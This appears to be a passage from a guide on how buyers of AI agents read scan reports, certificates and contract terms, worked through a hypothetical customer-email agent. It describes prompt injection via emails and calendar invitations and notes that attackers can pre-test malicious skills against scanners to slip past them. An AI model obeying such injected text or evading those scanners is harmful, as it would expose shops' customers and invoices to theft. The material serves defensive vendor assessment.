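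Basic faults matter even against skilled attackers. According to Anne W, Cyber Essentials began when government analysts investigated attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable, but one or more of five basic controls would have stopped each attack. Basic faults may well matter as much in AI agents, since a mail tool that can write to anyone is useful to expert attackers as well as beginners.

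Certificates also give buyers leverage. A small buyer can't inspect a seller's servers, but it can refuse to sign without a certificate. In DSIT's survey, certificate holders said that a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required a certificate. St James's Place got thousands of independent businesses to adopt the same controls, which it could hardly have done with advice alone. Certificates also save buyers work. Among certificate holders, 48% said they spent less time checking a potential supplier that was certified.

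Scan reports also record what the seller knew. Suppose a scan in March shows the seller that the email agent can write to any address, and in June an attacker uses this to steal invoices. The buyer can cite the March report in a dispute, which gives the seller a reason to fix the flaw soon after the scan. Payment cards work a little like this. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for an untruthful questionnaire, but a card brand can fine a shop if the shop's failure to meet the standard leads to a breach.

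DSIT's survey found no sign that certification makes companies complacent, which is the usual objection to it. Certificate holders rated their worry about a cyber attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified, though worried organisations may be more likely to apply.

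## Using a scan result or certificate in a decision

The buyer of the email agent has a scan report and a certificate, and must decide whether to sign, on what terms, and with which permissions enabled. A regulator with the same documents must decide whether to investigate, and a board must decide whether the company can accept the remaining risk. All three can read the documents in the same order, starting with questions that take a few minutes to answer and can make the rest of the report irrelevant.

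### The order of reading

The first things to check in a scan report or certificate are the product's name, its version and the test date. A scan from April may cover build 118 when the seller now offers build 131. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to ask for a bill of materials, which lists the models, libraries, data sources and services in a product, with their versions. Customers should ask again after a major model update. If the model on the current list isn't the one in the scan report, the report's attack success rates were measured on a different product.

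Next, the buyer can list the tools and permissions the tester enabled beside those the agent will have in deployment. Anything only in the second list is untested. The difference may be in an appendix, for example in a note that the mail tool ran in simulation mode.

The report should also state the edition and level of the framework, so the buyer can check that they include the few requirements that matter most to it, such as human approval of refunds. The buyer should also check the level of any listing in the STAR for AI programme. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which runs the programme, Level 1 rests on the company's own answers to a questionnaire, and the label "Valid-AI-ted" means that an automated system has scored those answers. Level 2 also requires a third-party ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Since an ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't normally include adversarial tests, a company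 could reach Level 2 without having its agent tested in this way.

The buyer should find out who did the assessment and who paid for it. A conflict of interest should reduce trust in a pass more than in a reported failure. If an assessor paid by the seller reports a serious failure, the buyer can usually believe it, because the assessor had a reason to leave it out. A pass from the same assessor needs evidence that the buyer can check. The buyer should also ask the seller to state in writing whether it commissioned other assessments in the past year.

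Exclusions include tests that failed to run, as well as parts the assessor left out on purpose. At least one of ClawHub's three scanners gave no usable result for 3,185 of the 65,175 skills that Xiong and Zhang studied. When a registry can't evaluate an item, they recommend treating it as unresolved instead of clean. If a report on the email agent lists 300 attacks and no successes, but 90 timed out, the tester has evidence from only 210.

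The raw results take longer to read than the grade, so a buyer with little time should look at the lowest pillar score and the transcripts of the worst successful attacks. The buyer can also check a random sample of the judge's verdicts. If one verdict in ten is wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one mistake. Reading 30 transcripts may take an hour or two.

For each serious finding, the buyer needs to know what the seller changed and who confirmed that the change works. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to verify that a fix deals with the risk in their own set-up. For example, the seller might stop the agent from sending messages to outside addresses by default, but a buyer whose staff forward messages to couriers might have to turn that setting off and would then still be exposed.

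The last question is what has changed since the tests, and a release log from the test date to the present should answer it.

A regulator may hold reports on many companies, so it can also compare assessors. If one assessor passes nearly every client and others fail a fifth of theirs, the regulator can ask that assessor for its raw results first. Board members will rarely read transcripts. For them, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends a register of AI vendors that records each vendor's risk rating, the state of its evidence and any open risks, with an owner and a deadline for each. A board should spend most of its time on the open risks, since a list of valid certificates gives it little to decide.

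### What a clean result is worth

The pool of skills that people labelled by hand gives an estimate of how much a clean report should reassure a buyer. About 39% of all the skills in the pool had a problem, compared with 24% of those that no scanner flagged.

The calculation is easier with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

odds after a clean result = odds before × P(clean | problem) / P(clean | acceptable)

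In the pool, a clean result cut the odds of a problem by about half, from about 0.64 (0.39/0.61) to about 0.32 (0.24/0.76). If a buyer starts with a 10% chance of a problem, halving the odds takes them from 0.11 to about 0.056, which is a chance of about 5%.

The table applies the same method to other starting points. A flag from at least one of the three scanners multiplied the odds by about 2.1.

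| Chance of a problem before scanning | After no scanner flags it | After at least one flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% |
| 39% | 24% | 57% |
| 60% | 43% | 76% |

Reviewers labelled only a sample, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.4 to 0.6. A 10% chance would then fall to between 4% and 6%.

Whether a drop in the chance of a problem from 10% to about 5.3% matters depends on how much the problem would cost. Suppose it would cost the buyer $200,000 and the product is worth $15,000 to the buyer. Before the scan, the expected loss is $20,000, which is more than the product is worth, so the buyer should decline. After a clean scan, the expected loss is about $10,600, so the buyer should accept. If the problem would cost $1 million, the expected loss after a clean scan would still be about $53,000, and the buyer should decline either way.

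The ratio of one half may not apply to other systems, mainly because it depends on the scanner. With the error rates Yang and colleagues measured for the best version of skill-vetter, a clean result would cut the chance that a skill is malicious from 10% to about 0.8%. With the error rates of ClawHub's own static engine, which missed nearly all the malicious skills, the chance would still be about 9%.

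The pool was also small, and its reviewers counted milder concerns as well as malice. An attacker who tests a skill against the same scanners before publishing it will get a clean result almost every time. These scanners read files, but the main risk with the email agent is how it behaves when a stranger emails it.

Repairs also change the calculation. If every seller keeps fixing what the scanner flags until the scan is clean, good and bad products all end up with clean results, and the ratio rises to 1. The repairs may well have made the products safer, but the final report no longer helps a buyer tell good products from bad ones, so a buyer should ask for the first round of results.

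A second clean scan doesn't halve the odds again if it uses the same scanner or one that misses the same problems. The first halving already accounts for all three of ClawHub's scanners.

### Deciding on the email agent

Suppose the buyer is a shop that gets 200 customer emails a day. The email agent scored a B overall but only 40 out of 100 for excessive agency, the pillar that measures whether it stays within its authority. Its certificate is eight months old. The seller replaced the agent's model two months ago, after the scan and the latest tests it has shown the buyer.

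| Gap | Further test | Contract term | Restriction for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak score for staying within its authority | Send forbidden calls straight to the runtime, then attack the whole agent in a copy of the shop's set-up | The seller fixes any confirmed breach within 30 days, or the shop can leave without penalty | No refunds, and replies only to the sender |
| Certificate eight months old | Read the results of all tests since the certificate | The seller sends every new test report, including failures | No new permissions until the results arrive |
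| Model replaced since the tests | Repeat the old attacks on the new model and add new ones | Notice before the next change, with access to the new model for testing | An employee approves every reply |

The weak score matters most because it concerns the harm the shop fears. The transcripts may show whether the agent lost points for something the shop could tolerate, such as filing messages in the wrong folder, or for sending invoices to strangers. In either case, the shop can limit the damage without relying on the seller. It can set its own mail server to block the agent's messages to anyone who hasn't written in, and give the agent a database account that can read orders but not payment details.

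The age of the certificate matters less if the retests took place. A scheme with tests at least every three months should have produced two more sets of results by the eighth month. If the seller can't provide them, the shop should worry more about the missing tests than about the date.

Attack success rates measured before the model changed don't apply to the new model. If the shop or a firm it hires tries 60 different new attacks and none works, the shop can be 95% confident that attacks like these succeed less than about 5% of the time. That may be enough to let the model send delivery dates, but probably not to let it issue refunds. A right to return to the old model would also help, though the seller may be unable to offer it if the developer has withdrawn that version.

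On this evidence, the shop could reasonably sign a short contract and use the agent only to draft replies. At 30 seconds per draft, checking 200 emails a day will take an employee 100 minutes. Once the tests pass, the shop can let the agent send simple replies without review, then replies with invoices. The shop might always require human approval for refunds. The approver has to see the recipient and any attachments as well as the text.

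Some answers should stop the purchase. If the runtime allows a forbidden call, the seller needs to fix the bug before the agent gets access to real customers. If the seller refuses to provide a test copy, the shop can keep the agent in draft mode or buy another one. A promise of compensation wouldn't make up for either problem, since a small seller may be unable to pay after a large breach. But a shop that only wants an agent to answer questions about opening hours, with no access to orders, could accept the B and skip most of this work.

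### Getting the missing evidence from the seller

The shop can use the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire instead of writing its own questions. The alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) describes it as a tool companies can use to assess themselves or a vendor. The current version, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), lists each control with questions about it and includes a section where the company justifies its answers and gives evidence.

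Reading all 320 answers at five minutes each would take more than three working days, so the shop could start with those on agent boundaries, logging, product changes and fixes for audit findings. It should give the evidence behind an answer more weight than the "yes". For example, a seller with a written policy on agent boundaries could sincerely answer "yes", so the shop should ask for the configuration that enforces the policy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* suggests using its listings in a similar way, to find areas that need further review.

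The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also recommends that customers require an "Application Assurance Report" before signing and then periodically, for example once a year. Under its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the seller compiles the report from its own audits and penetration tests and from evidence supplied by the companies that provide its model and services, so a small buyer doesn't have to investigate every supplier. But the seller chooses what to include, so the report deserves no more trust than the seller's other statements until someone checks it. CSA therefore recommends that the contract give customers a right to audit both the report and its evidence, and suggests spot-checking the most important items.

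A yearly report is too infrequent for an agent whose model can change in any week. The provider guidelines partly address this by calling for notice when the product's suppliers change. The shop's contract should also require notice when the same supplier introduces a new model.

### What US federal buyers now require

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many US federal agencies, has written some of these terms into a standard clause. The clause takes effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). It covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

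*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can run its own automated assessments of the model and can suspend its use at any time. The assessments can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include security tests. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the model perform worse. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the Wiley alert.

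The clause also overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service. This could matter a great deal for testing, which many model providers restrict in their standard terms.

The duty to report within seven days applies to changes that make the product worse, but the contractor may not know that a change has done so. A seller that believes its new model is safer might report nothing, even if the model is easier to hijack through email. Requiring notice of every model change would avoid this problem. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, writes that the GSA clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure, but acknowledges that they lack GSA's bargaining power.

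A small shop probably can't negotiate a right to suspend payment whenever it likes. It has a better chance of getting two weeks with the new model before the switch, which is easy for the seller to provide if it already runs both versions.

GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its normal rules, and a formal rulemaking with public comments will follow, so the terms may change. The terms described here rely on notice and on the government's own tests, and a certificate doesn't replace either.

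### When to test again

The Cloud Security Alliance advises independent penetration tests at set intervals and after major system changes. It also tells providers to plan for extra assessments after events such as a new model, a change in regulation or a security incident. The buyer still has to decide which checks to repeat, and a full retest is often unnecessary.

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
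|---|---|---|
| New model | It may obey attacks that the old one ignored | All attacks on the whole agent, plus new ones |
| New tool | It may give attackers a way in or a way to do damage | Direct calls to the tool, and attacks that combine it with the others |
| Wider permissions | An attack that once failed for lack of access may now work | Every old attack in which the agent attempted a forbidden action |
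| New class of attack | Nobody has tried it on this agent | The new attacks, on the current version |

A calendar tool, for example, looks harmless, but it lets the agent read invitations from strangers, and an invitation can contain a prompt injection.

The seller can't be expected to report every trigger, because it is usually the buyer's own staff who widen permissions, perhaps by giving the agent a second mailbox. The buyer should therefore keep a record of its settings and name someone who must approve changes. That person can also follow updates to threat lists. The buyer doesn't need to test every new technique in MITRE ATLAS, but it should test any that targets a tool the agent uses.

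Sellers that release a new version every week could run a fixed set of 50 attacks on each release and keep the full test for larger changes. If the attacks were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. If each had a 2% chance, all 50 would fail about a third of the time, and the short test would miss the weakness. A clean short test therefore supports releasing a small change but is a poor reason to postpone the next full test.

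### When two reports conflict

Suppose a scanner reports a 2% attack success rate for the email agent and an audit firm reports 12%. The buyer should first check whether both tested the same version with the same tools, counted the same number of attempts and used the same definition of success. If they didn't, both figures may be right, and the buyer should give more weight to the test that was closer to its own set-up.

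Some scan results and certificates seem to conflict but are compatible. Koc and colleagues describe SkillSpector's findings as advisory signals that shouldn't block an installation on their own. A SkillSpector warning that a skill can issue refunds therefore doesn't contradict another scanner's verdict that the skill is clean. Similarly, a certificate for good management is compatible with a scan that found a way to hijack the agent.

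If the two tests were comparable, someone can rescore both sets of saved answers using the same written criterion. If the gap remains, the next step is to repeat the audit firm's successful attacks on the current version. An attack that still works shows that the current version is vulnerable. If none works, the seller may have fixed the flaw, or the audit firm may have counted failures as successes, and the transcripts should show which.

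If the buyer has to decide before anyone can settle which report is right, it can act on the worse one where doing so causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, for example by switching off attachments for two weeks. But rejecting every product with one bad report would be too strict, because about 43% of the labelled skills that at least one scanner flagged were acceptable.
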